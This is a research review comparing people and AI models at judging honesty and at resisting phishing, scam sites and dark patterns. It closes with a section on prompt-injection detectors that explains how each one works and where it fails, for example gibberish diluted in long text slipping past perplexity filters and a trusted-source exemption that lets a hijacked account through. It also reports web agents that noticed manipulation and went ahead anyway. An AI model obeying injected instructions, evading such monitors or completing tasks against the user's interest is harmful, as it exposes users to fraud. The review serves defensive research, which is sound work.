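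*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a summary from Michigan State University, describes a study in which interviewers questioned people about cheating and a model judged whether they were lying. The model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It therefore accused 80.5% of the honest people, almost as large a share as of the liars (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would be 53%, close to the 54% that people usually achieve, but judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they accuse honest people.

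Markowitz and Levine also used interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. The model scored below chance on these, and when the researchers made lies as rare as they are in real life, its accuracy fell to 15.9%. The base-rate formula explains how a score can fall so far. With the accuracy figures from the cheating study, it gives:

- half the people lying: 0.5 × 19.5% + 0.5 × 85.8% = 52.7%
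- a tenth of them lying: 0.9 × 19.5% + 0.1 × 85.8% = 26.1%

The model misjudges most honest people, so its score falls in the second case, where there are more of them. The 15.9% score is lower still, so the model probably did even worse on the honest speakers in those interviews. If a tenth of the speakers had been lying, it could have recognised at most 18% of the honest ones. People's truth bias makes them more accurate when most speakers are honest.

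According to Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, background information sometimes made Gemini 1.5 Flash more suspicious and sometimes more trusting, but rarely more accurate. Telling it to act as an FBI analyst or a first-year student also changed its bias without improving its accuracy. By contrast, people who received useful context in Blair, Levine and Shaw's experiments were right 75% of the time. This is an advantage for people over Gemini 1.5 Flash, but all 12 studies used only that model, and Markowitz and Levine limit their warning to "certain large language models".

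### What examples and training add

Gemini 1.5 Flash had no special preparation for detecting lies. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) tried preparing models by showing them labelled examples before they answered, and by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a particular task. They used three datasets. The first contained 121 statements from court trials. The second contained 320 videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked, either honestly or with instructions to lie. The third was the full set of 1,600 hotel reviews from which Barkett and colleagues drew their sample.

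The table gives the accuracy of models that read only the text, including transcripts of the videos. RoBERTa is a much smaller language model from 2019.

| Model | Trial statements | Instructed lies | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown examples | 79.6% | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 69.6% | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 67.9% | 88.1% |

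Most of these scores are well above the 54% that people usually achieve, although the study didn't test people on the same material. The larger models had no consistent advantage over RoBERTa. On instructed lies, GPT-4o did barely better than people typically do, even when given examples.

Asking the models to justify their verdicts lowered accuracy on the trial statements and helped only occasionally elsewhere. The justifications often mentioned how detailed or vague a statement was. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of the instructed-lie transcripts and classified all 16 as lies, but 11 of the speakers were honest. One honest speaker, complaining about a peer, had referred to "that whole reason" without saying what the reason was, as people often do in conversation.

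In Levine's terms, the models seem to have treated detail as a cue instead of assessing the content. But their justifications are weak evidence of how they reached their verdicts, because they gave the verdict before the reason.

### Do the gains carry over to new material?

High scores on the hotel reviews may have little to do with honesty. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while the fakes came from workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A program can learn to tell the two groups of writers apart without learning anything about lying. The fakes also resemble each other. When Miah and colleagues retrieved the ten examples most similar to a fake review, about seven were also fake. In the other two collections, only about five of the ten had the same label, truthful or deceptive, as the statement being tested.

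The trial statements have two different problems. Their labels depend on the outcome of the trial, so a program that does well may partly be predicting verdicts, and there are very few statements. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) first tested models on about a dozen of them, then repeated the test on ten different divisions of the collection. On a measure that combines precision and detection rate, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model fell from 78 to 61 in the repeated test, while GPT-4o, which saw four examples each time, fell from 85 to 78. Without examples, GPT-4o averaged 54 in the repeated test, so the examples helped a lot, at least on this collection.

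*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested whether lying itself leaves traces in text. Participants argued for a given statement and reported what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the statement, whether or not it was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth is being deceptive when they argue that the Earth circles the Sun. Some of the models had done well on established datasets, but all of them scored near chance on these arguments.

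The large language models called most of the arguments honest, and larger versions had the same bias. When asked to reason step by step, the models were biased towards "deceptive" instead. Their explanations often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, which is a mistake when a writer argues insincerely for something true. This mistake may matter less in fraud, where the deception usually includes a false factual claim, such as one about who sent an invoice. A monitor can check such a claim without knowing what the sender believes.

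The broadest evidence is in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which combined results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for equal numbers of truths and lies. Large language models, which researchers had mostly prompted without fine-tuning, did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical methods. Smaller language models, mostly fine-tuned, did 3.5 points better than those methods.

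Even the 74.4% may be too high for new material. Only 24% of the classifiers in the wider review were tested on a separate collection of statements, and predicted accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in such tests. Earlier studies found that a program trained to recognise insincere opinions could fall to chance when judging false statements of intention. Only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and about a quarter used the hotel reviews.

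The classifiers also made poor use of the base rate. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% a program would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

People who score statements against a list of criteria reach about 70% accuracy, and Loconte and colleagues suspect a general ceiling of 70% to 75% for judging honesty from words. Hartwig and Bond's finding that liars and truth-tellers behave very similarly would help explain such a limit. The estimate depends on the methods and datasets that researchers have used so far, so the limit remains unproven.

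The evidence is also out of date. Loconte and colleagues' literature search ended in March 2025, and the newest models that Barkett and colleagues tested came out that April. Samaradiwakara and colleagues published in July 2026 but used GPT-4o and smaller models of about the same age. These studies cannot show whether the best models of late 2026 judge honesty better than people. Newer models object to false premises far more often than older ones did, so they may well be better at catching lies that contradict information available to them, but this would not help them catch lies that don't.

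### How people react when a model accuses someone

Even an accurate model may be of little use if people ignore its warnings. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues examined this problem in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Computers in Human Behavior, 2026). They describe earlier research in which programs trained on interview transcripts were 77% accurate, compared with 55% for ordinary judges and 59% for experts. An organisation might therefore want to show staff a program's verdicts and let them make the final decision.

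In the new experiment, 373 people each judged ten short statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. Half the statements were deceptive. Beside each statement, participants saw a verdict from a fictitious AI on a scale from −50 for a confident "lie" to 50 for a confident "true", and they gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% of the time for others.

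Participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's verdict when it called a statement a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called a statement true. Their answers differed most from the AI's when it was most confident that a statement was a lie. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues conclude that people resist an AI more when it confidently judges that someone is lying.

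Part of this effect may be arithmetic, because someone who ignored the AI and always answered "probably true" would be further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one. The researchers also assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

The loss of accuracy is clearer. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the better AI scored 0.90 alone, while participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. Those who saw the weaker AI's verdicts scored 0.57, not significantly different from that AI's 0.54.

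Overconfidence is one possible reason. Participants compared their performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI did better) to 10 (they did better). Even those with the 89% AI rated themselves slightly better on average, at 5.95. People who thought they had done better than the AI tended to depart further from its verdicts. The researchers suggest that people may also be cautious because false accusations have social consequences, although a false accusation in this experiment would have harmed no one.

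Earlier research suggests that human involvement can reduce accuracy even more. In a 2021 experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts. People may be more willing to accept a program's verdict when they ask for it. In a 2024 study by von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, some participants could choose whether to see an algorithm's verdict. Those who asked for it were more likely to follow the algorithm's accusations than participants who saw the verdict without asking.

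Whether people are wrong to reject an AI's accusation also depends on how common lies are. If only 100 of 10,000 messages were lies, an AI that was right 89% of the time on both lies and truths would accuse 89 liars and 1,089 honest senders. A person who dismissed every accusation would be right about 92% of them, but would let all 100 lies through.

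## Who is fooled more often by the same scams and deceptive web pages?

A person or a model can fall for a scam without judging anyone's honesty, by paying an invoice or leaving a box ticked. Some researchers ask people or models to label messages and websites as fraudulent or genuine. Others give them an ordinary task and record whether they do what the fraudster wants. The fairest comparison gives people and models the same material and instructions. Experiments on deceptive web pages have done this, but phishing researchers mostly test people and models on different collections.

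### Phishing websites

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave six models the screenshot, web address and page code of 19,131 real phishing sites and 243 genuine ones. The models' answers fell into three main groups: phishing, benign and uncertain. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Phishing sites flagged | Phishing sites "uncertain" | Genuine sites flagged | Genuine sites "uncertain" |
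|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.86% | 5.19% | 2.88% | 22.22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.47% | 6.69% | 6.17% | 4.53% |
| Llama | 70.06% | 0.22% | 6.58% | 0% |
| Qwen | 65.21% | 29.59% | 1.23% | 30.86% |

GPT-4.1's usefulness depends on whether its "uncertain" answers trigger a warning. If only "phishing" answers do, its likelihood ratio is about 33, although that rests on seven false positives. If "uncertain" answers do too, GPT-4.1 warns about 99% of the phishing sites but also 25% of the genuine ones, and the ratio drops to 4. Gemini's ratio would be 9 under this second rule, because it was less often uncertain about genuine sites.

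The closest human baseline comes from *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which collected 7,050 responses in two studies. People spotted 51% of ordinary phishing pages and recognised 86% of genuine ones, so they flagged phishing pages 3.6 times as often as genuine pages. The comparison with models is indirect, because the pages were different and Ji and Kim's genuine sites belonged to brands that a large model probably knows. But the two commercial models caught so much more phishing, while wrongly flagging genuine pages less often, that they probably have a real advantage.

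People did better, at 62%, on phishing pages altered to evade automatic detectors. They spotted 85% of the pages whose alterations looked like typos, so a change that helps a page evade a detector can also make it look wrong to people.

### The brand and the address

A phishing page has to look like the brand it imitates, but it usually can't use that brand's real web address. A model can therefore name the brand from a screenshot and check whether the address belongs to that brand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini named the imitated brand about 94% of the time from the screenshot, but only about 30% of the time from the address alone.

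Giving a model both a page's screenshot and its address did not always help. Llama's score fell from 89% with the screenshot alone to 63% when Ji and Kim added the address. It may be safer to identify the brand first and then check the address in a separate step.

Genuine sites can fail this check too. Ji and Kim also tested older image-recognition systems that compare logos with a list of brands and their addresses, and some of the errors on genuine sites involved a brand and its parent company. The monitor can also create the mismatch. Ji and Kim stripped and shortened the page code to fit the models' limits, which left parts of some pages missing. GPT-4.1 was uncertain about 54 genuine sites, and its explanations mentioned mismatched content for 43 of them.

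Persuasive wording is a weaker clue, because honest senders also write "act now". *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (Hamid, Jha and Rahimi, 2026) scored emails on vocabulary that suggests urgency, trust, greed and similar appeals. A classifier using only these scores would rank a random malicious email as more suspicious than a random safe one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

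### Phishing emails

*Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) gives a human baseline for detecting phishing emails. People who judged its invented workplace emails caught 74.7% of the phishing attempts and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate emails.

*JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) tested three language models and Jev, a model built to choose between fixed answers without writing text, on another collection of emails, about half of which were phishing. The four models caught 92% to 98% of the phishing emails, but only 65% to 71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. Jev did best on every measure, yet its scores imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails.

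If these rates held for 10,000 emails, 100 of them phishing, people would catch 75 of the phishing emails and wrongly flag about 1,110 legitimate ones, while Jev would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 3,780. People and Jev were tested on different collections of emails, which may explain part of the gap.

False-positive rates also vary with language. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla. The model caught 88.9% of the phishing emails in English, but these percentages are consistent with a test of only nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, in which case the detection rate would be very rough.

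People who know they are judging emails are also more alert than people at work. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants worked through an inbox in a simulated everyday setting. An email asking for credit card details fooled 30% of them, a fake Google document 70%, a request for university login details 82%, and a message that seemed to come from someone they knew 88%. As in the NIST exercises, the emails that best fitted the recipients' routine tended to fool many people. Truth-default theory also predicts this, since a familiar name gives people little reason to check.

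The nearest equivalent for models is *ScamWorld* (2026), in which web agents (models that operate a browser) tried to complete tasks on reconstructed scam sites. Depending on the model, they took the final harmful step in 11% to 35% of attempts. They took that step in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet, so agents that resist phishing may still pay for goods that never arrive. In 45% of the attempts where the scam worked, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before acting.

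ScamWorld's rates are mostly lower than those in the inbox experiment, but this doesn't establish that agents are safer than people, because the scams and tasks were different and ScamWorld reports no human score.

### Scams that unfold over several messages

A scam conversation gives a monitor more evidence as it goes on, but a warning may come too late. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested this with 300 artificial conversations about renting a home. They wrote 20 rental settings and gave each one legitimate version and four fraudulent ones:

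- The contact has no authority to act for the landlord or company.
- The contact may be a real person but has no control over this particular property.
- The renter does not have enough independent evidence to proceed.
- The contact and property are genuine, but the payment or application goes through an unauthorised channel.

Each version came in openly suspicious, neutral and reassuring styles. In the live test, a model read the conversation in up to five instalments. After each one, it chose to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named any part of the story that had failed. Xu and colleagues counted every choice except "continue" as an intervention.

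| Model | Scams where it intervened | Legitimate cases where it intervened | Scams where its first intervention named the right fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Claude or either GPT model intervened in a scam, it did so before the contact made the harmful request. Llama intervened more often in legitimate conversations than in scams, so its warnings were misleading. No model explicitly endorsed a harmful request, but Qwen never objected to anything either, so it would not have protected the renter.

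The models often intervened without identifying what was wrong. When the contact had no control over the property, Claude intervened in 51 of 60 cases but gave the right reason in only 16. The renter needs the right reason to know what to check. For example, looking up a letting agent in the company's staff directory won't show that the agent has no right to let this flat.

Xu and colleagues also gave each model the finished conversation and asked for a single verdict. Claude named the right fault in 63.3% of scams, down from 81.3% in the live test, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from 44.6% to 26.3%, but GPT-4o improved from 34.2% to 49.6%. The live test had also asked the models repeatedly and shown them their earlier answers, so the differences do not isolate the effect of seeing the whole conversation.

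Here too, the models' advice did not match the faults they identified. When reading finished conversations, GPT-4.1 mini correctly identified a false claim of authority in 31 of 60 cases but still advised the renter to continue in all of them. GPT-4o advised continuing in all 60 legitimate conversations, even though it named a fault in every one.

The contact's messages were fixed, so these scammers could not answer an objection as the caller in Salina did. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether a renter would have noticed the same faults sooner.

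### Predicting the next line

Many scammers follow a script, so a monitor can also compare the conversation with that script. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors. At each point in a call, the models classified the call as a scam or not, predicted the caller's next line and explained the caller's aim. The predictions are meant to make listeners certain enough to hang up when the caller makes a predicted demand.

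The best trained model classified 98% of the test examples correctly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o without this training. GPT-4o missed almost no scams, but its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the legitimate calls. The share was about two thirds for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 2% for the best trained model. However, all the legitimate examples followed one scenario, a police officer issuing a summons.

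Kim and colleagues then had 98 people listen to a simulated scam call and rate their suspicion. When the caller asked for financial information, the average rating was 6.27 with predictions at every stage, 6.00 with a single warning and 5.23 with no help. At the end of the call, the averages were 5.73, 5.63 and 4.43. Help from the model kept people more suspicious, but at these two stages predictions raised suspicion only slightly more than a single warning did. Nobody heard a genuine prosecutor, so the experiment doesn't show whether predictions would also make people distrust honest callers.

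### Gathering outside evidence

A monitor can also look for the facts it lacks. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built a system that investigates suspicious websites using two small models. One plans the investigation and interprets the evidence, while the other makes quick choices such as which link to follow. The system can open pages, fill in forms with invented details and search the web for a company's name or phone number.

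On one site, ReDence found a well-known retailer's logo above an offer of a free backpack, but the web address did not match the retailer. A countdown restarted when it reached zero, and the names of the supposed winners did not link to any profiles. After ReDence completed a survey and a prize draw, the site asked for credit card details. ReDence found the last three clues by using the site, so a detector that only read the first page would have missed them.

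ReDence missed 31 of 1,551 scam sites (2%) and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 genuine ones (3.1%). Two researchers with long experience of scams investigated 60 of the same scam sites, with the same two-minute limit per site as ReDence. They correctly agreed on 37, misjudged 10 and reached no conclusion on 13. The comparison is nearly direct, but only two people took part, and a site counted as detected only if both were right. When Kaur and colleagues scored the two researchers separately on 30 other scam sites, one caught 24 and the other 27.

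The researchers recorded 2.8 relevant findings per correctly identified site, and ReDence recorded 7. After the earlier test on 30 scam sites, the researchers read reports by the larger model whose investigations Kaur and colleagues used to train ReDence. They said that with more time they could have found many of the extra details in those reports, such as conflicting phone numbers on different pages. If the same is true of ReDence's findings, its advantage may come more from speed and thoroughness than from better judgment.

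In October 2026, Kaur and colleagues ran ReDence on 552,809 newly certified websites. It flagged 4,054, and a manual check confirmed that 4,042 were scams. At the 3.1% false-positive rate from the earlier test, it would have wrongly flagged about 17,000. It probably did much better partly because the genuine sites in the test offered the same kinds of products and services as the scams, which made them harder to clear than an average website. The researchers also checked 2,000 of the sites ReDence had cleared and found one scam.

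Existing browser protections had the same weakness that ScamWorld found in agents. At least one of four tools had flagged 61.2% of the scam sites that tried to steal passwords and other credentials, but only 17.4% of the other scam sites.

### Agents, people and supervised agents

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users against their own interest, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested them on six agents, on people, and on people supervising an agent.

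Four of the agents combined a general-purpose model with software for controlling a browser. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, were designed to operate computers. All the agents resisted fake popularity and most other social pressure, but they seldom mentioned the manipulation. None recognised more than six of the 16 patterns. They often avoided the manipulation by accident, because they chose the first or cheapest item.

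Agents sometimes noticed a problem but did not act on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 saw that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it ticked. On a site that slipped an extra item into the basket, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

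In the second phase, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it run to approve the agent's actions or skip it to reject them. These are some of the results, as shares who avoided the pattern:

| Dark pattern | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the basket | Avoided | 70.0% | 100.0% |
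| Boxes already ticked | Asked user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | Asked user | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | Asked user | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Unnecessary registration | Asked user | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | Asked user | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| False urgency | Avoided | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the patterns when working alone and 85% as supervisors. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the declines could be due to chance.

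People working alone mostly failed because they hurried or followed habit. Five said they missed the disguised information because they scanned for whatever stood out. Others registered because they thought websites normally required it. But people were better than the general-purpose agents at acting on a mismatch between the basket and the task. When the basket held an extra item, 70% of people noticed and removed it, while all four agents bought it.

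Supervisors failed in another way, by looking mainly where the agent looked. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, and some never saw the products that the agent had passed over. They avoided many patterns by rejecting any unexpected step, often without identifying the manipulation. When Operator stopped to ask about registration, the request often failed to protect the user because the supervisor saw nothing wrong with registering.

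### Why two direct comparisons disagree

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that dark patterns worked on agents much more often than on people. They tested 200 people and six agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites. The dark patterns worked on people in 31.0% of attempts at the generated tasks and 33.4% of attempts at the real ones. Across the agents, the rates ranged from 59.6% to 78.5% on the generated tasks and from 55.0% to 71.4% on the real ones. The paper's summary says that the patterns worked on agents in over 70% of tasks, but on the real websites only the GPT-4o agent exceeded 70%.

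The generated tasks were somewhat unfair to agents, because an agent tried each one first and the software used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. That unfairness can't explain the gap on the real websites.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found no such gap. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites, and 25 of their 29 participants believed that the patterns belonged to the sites. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns and the five agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3%, a difference that was not statistically detectable. The human failure rate of 32.5% is almost the same as in DECEPTICON, so the two studies differ in their results for agents.

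Fake popularity worked on DECEPTICON's agents in 60% to 94% of the generated tasks, against 17.7% for people, but SusBench's agents resisted it more than 92% of the time. In the SusBench example, it promoted a free trial that the user had not requested, so an agent could decline. DECEPTICON included tasks such as buying the best air fryer, where popularity seems relevant to the choice. Agents may be good at refusing offers unrelated to the task but much worse at discounting false information that seems relevant to it. Neither study tested this explanation, and they also used different websites and agent software.

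More reasoning can make the second problem worse. With a small allowance for reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up for an air fryer, calling it "classic marketing". With a large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the ad as a sign that the air fryer might be worthwhile and bought one. Dark patterns worked on this model in 37.6% of tasks at the smallest allowance and 71.2% at the largest. They also worked more often on larger versions of Qwen, although the smallest version completed so few tasks that it may have avoided some traps only by getting stuck. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the most capable agents were the most vulnerable. A single dark pattern worked on the agents in that study 41% of the time, but the study had no human participants.

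How often an agent is fooled also depends on what it can see. In SusBench, agents that read the page's code usually found the faint button for closing a pop-up and avoided at least 93% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 65.5% for agents that saw only screenshots. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, probably because the other agents sometimes received the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it.

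### Who leads at which task

| Task | Better performance | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling phishing websites | Probably the best models | Different websites |
| Labelling phishing emails | Models catch more, people raise fewer false alarms | Different emails |
| Investigating a scam site in two minutes | Probably ReDence | Same collection, but only two people |
| Avoiding dark patterns on live consumer sites | No detectable difference | Same tasks |
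| Avoiding dark patterns in DECEPTICON | People | Same tasks, some made harder for agents |
| Resisting a scam conversation or a fraudulent payment page | Unknown | No human group |

The dark-pattern comparisons are the most direct, but the newest model they include is GPT-5, from 2025. More capable models might not have closed the gap with people since then, because larger models and longer reasoning often made agents easier to steer in DECEPTICON.

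## How do detectors check whether an instruction fits the task?

Unlike a dark pattern, which can work without telling an agent to do anything, a prompt injection nearly always contains an instruction that a detector can look for. Deciding whether the instruction fits the task is harder. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that sends a user's draft to a grammar checker, which returns advice such as "simplify complex sentences." This advice is an outside instruction that the assistant should follow. A detector that treats every outside instruction as an attack would block the help the user asked for.

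Some detectors receive only the suspect text. Others also receive the user's request, and a few receive the action the agent is about to take.

### Perplexity filters

Some of the earliest filters ignored the task altogether. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity is 20. A string of random characters might have a perplexity in the thousands. The filter flags anything above a chosen threshold.

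Some attackers use software that swaps tokens until the target model obeys. The result often contains gibberish, which is hard to predict, so a perplexity filter can catch it. But an instruction like "please send the invoice to our new address" is as predictable as the rest of an email, so it passes. Jia and colleagues cite later analyses that found such filters had limited effect.

Gibberish can also go undetected in a long text. If 1,980 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 and 20 gibberish tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole text is 21.3, hardly more than the 20 it would have without the gibberish. Scoring short passages separately would make the gibberish stand out, but it would do the same for serial numbers and web addresses.

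### Sentences that contradict the request

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, compare each sentence of an incoming text with the user's request. Their system, SONAR, uses a small natural language inference model to calculate two scores for each sentence:

alignment = P(request implies sentence) − P(request contradicts sentence)

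override = P(sentence contradicts request)

SONAR converts each sentence's alignment and override scores to standard deviations from the document's average, then subtracts alignment from override. It treats sentences as suspect if the result is unusually high for that document. It compares sentences only within a document because scores depend on the kind of text. In a technical manual where contradiction scores average 0.01, a sentence that scores 0.20 stands out, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

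SONAR then deletes the suspect sentences, along with nearby sentences that also conflict with the request or are closely linked to a suspect sentence. In a test with Llama 3 8B, attacks that told the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 25.5% of the time when SONAR deleted only the suspect sentences, and 1.4% of the time when it deleted the nearby ones too.

However, checking for contradiction misses some instructions that don't fit the task. Datta and colleagues point out that a planted request to answer in German does not contradict a request for a translation. SONAR therefore also treats any sentence that reads like a command as suspicious, which brings back the problem of the grammar checker.

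SONAR also deletes at least one sentence from every text of two or more sentences, because it picks the worst-scoring sentence when none stands out. This helps when every test document contains an attack, but on clean documents it lowered the models' scores for completing the user's task by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Deleting one sentence may do little harm to a summary, but it could remove the account number an assistant needs to pay a bill.

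### Comparing tasks

However attackers reword an injection, they still have to introduce a task that nobody authorised. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) uses this observation to detect injections. A language model summarises the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, as one or more tasks of two to five words each. It does the same for the incoming text, then labels each pair of tasks as related or unrelated. If an assistant's job is "email management", "delete message" is related to it and "send API token" is not (an API token works like a password for software). Calling the token an "access credential" should make no difference, because the task stays the same.

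The check can go wrong on an ordinary email. Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest message from the office manager. The message says that the kitchen will close on Friday for cleaning and asks everyone to label any food they leave in the fridge. A detector that compares the user's request with the email would proceed as follows:

1. It summarises the user's request as "summarise email".
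2. It looks for tasks in the message and finds one, "label food".
3. It compares the two and labels them unrelated.
4. Because the message contains an unrelated task, it reports an injection.

The verdict is wrong because the manager was asking the staff, not the assistant, to label their food, and a good summary would mention that request. To avoid this mistake, the detector has to identify who is supposed to carry out each task. It would then discard "label food", find nothing else to compare, and pass the message. If the message also contained a request for any AI assistant reading it to write a poem about autumn, the detector would correctly flag that request as out of place, even though a poem does no harm.

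Wang and colleagues encountered similar errors. With GPT-4.1 mini, PromptSleuth wrongly flagged 14.5% of the benign inputs in their own benchmark because it misclassified task-like passages as injections. With GPT-5 mini, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign inputs and missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks. Some of the paper's sample attacks are blunt, such as telling a translation assistant to say "hacked". On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that other researchers built, PromptSleuth with GPT-5 mini caught 96.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% of benign inputs.

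The result also depends on how broadly the detector describes the job. If the job is "email management", forwarding a confidential message to a stranger counts as related. "Summarise email" would exclude that, but also a reply the user might want the assistant to send. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the missed attacks to this problem, since a model may treat "write an email" and "send an email" as the same task.

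The paper's simplified prompt can cause false alarms for assistants with several jobs because it reports an injection if any two tasks are unrelated. For example, an assistant that manages both email and a calendar might flag "send email" because it has nothing to do with the calendar. The paper's formal algorithm avoids this by flagging a task only if it is unrelated to all the others.

### Telling helpful instructions from hostile ones

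Jia and colleagues sort inputs into three classes. A misaligned instruction is meant to override the task, an aligned instruction supports it, and a non-instruction input does neither. An input's class depends on the task as well as the text. For example, advice to use the active voice supports a request to edit a draft, but would be out of place in a restaurant review that the user wants summarised.

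AlignSentinel does not ask a model for its opinion. It measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. A model calculates attention many times over, in units called heads, which are arranged in layers. AlignSentinel pairs every token of the incoming text with every token of the user's request and records the attention between them in each head. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, that gives a list of 1,024 numbers for each pair. The simpler version of the system averages the lists:

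average = (1 / (n × m)) × (sum of the lists for all n × m pairs)

Here n is the number of tokens in the incoming text and m is the number in the request. A small classifier uses the average to assign the text to one of the three classes. A second version, which performs better, processes each pair before averaging so that the average does not hide a few unusual pairs.

The method works because attention from misaligned text to the request is weaker than attention from other text. Aligned and misaligned instructions can use similar words, however, and Jia and colleagues found that a classifier trained with all three classes detected attacks better than one that only separated attacks from everything else. They report that AlignSentinel substantially outperformed existing detectors on their own benchmark, which GPT-4o wrote for 80 imaginary agents, and also did well on another group's benchmark.

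In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) use attention to classify individual tokens, so their system can delete the injected words and let the agent continue. Both systems need access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give their customers.

### Tracing an action back to the text behind it

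AgentWatcher (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor that waits until the agent has chosen an action and then looks for the text that led to it. It measures the attention from the action's tokens to each part of the material the agent has read, and finds the ten-token stretch with the highest average attention. It keeps that stretch with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, then repeats the search until it has three extracts. If the agent uses a closed model, a separate open model can supply the attention values.

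A second language model reads these extracts, a short summary of the user's task, the agent's action and a list of written rules. Ten of the rules describe attacks, such as text disguised as a system message, requests for secrets and requests unrelated to the task. The rules for agents that use tools also include exemptions, one for instructions that the task requires and another for anything from a source the user named. For example, if the user asks the assistant to read Alice's email, instructions in that email count as benign.

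That last exemption prevents false alarms, but it would also protect an attacker who had taken over Alice's account. People are similarly vulnerable to messages that seem to come from someone they know.

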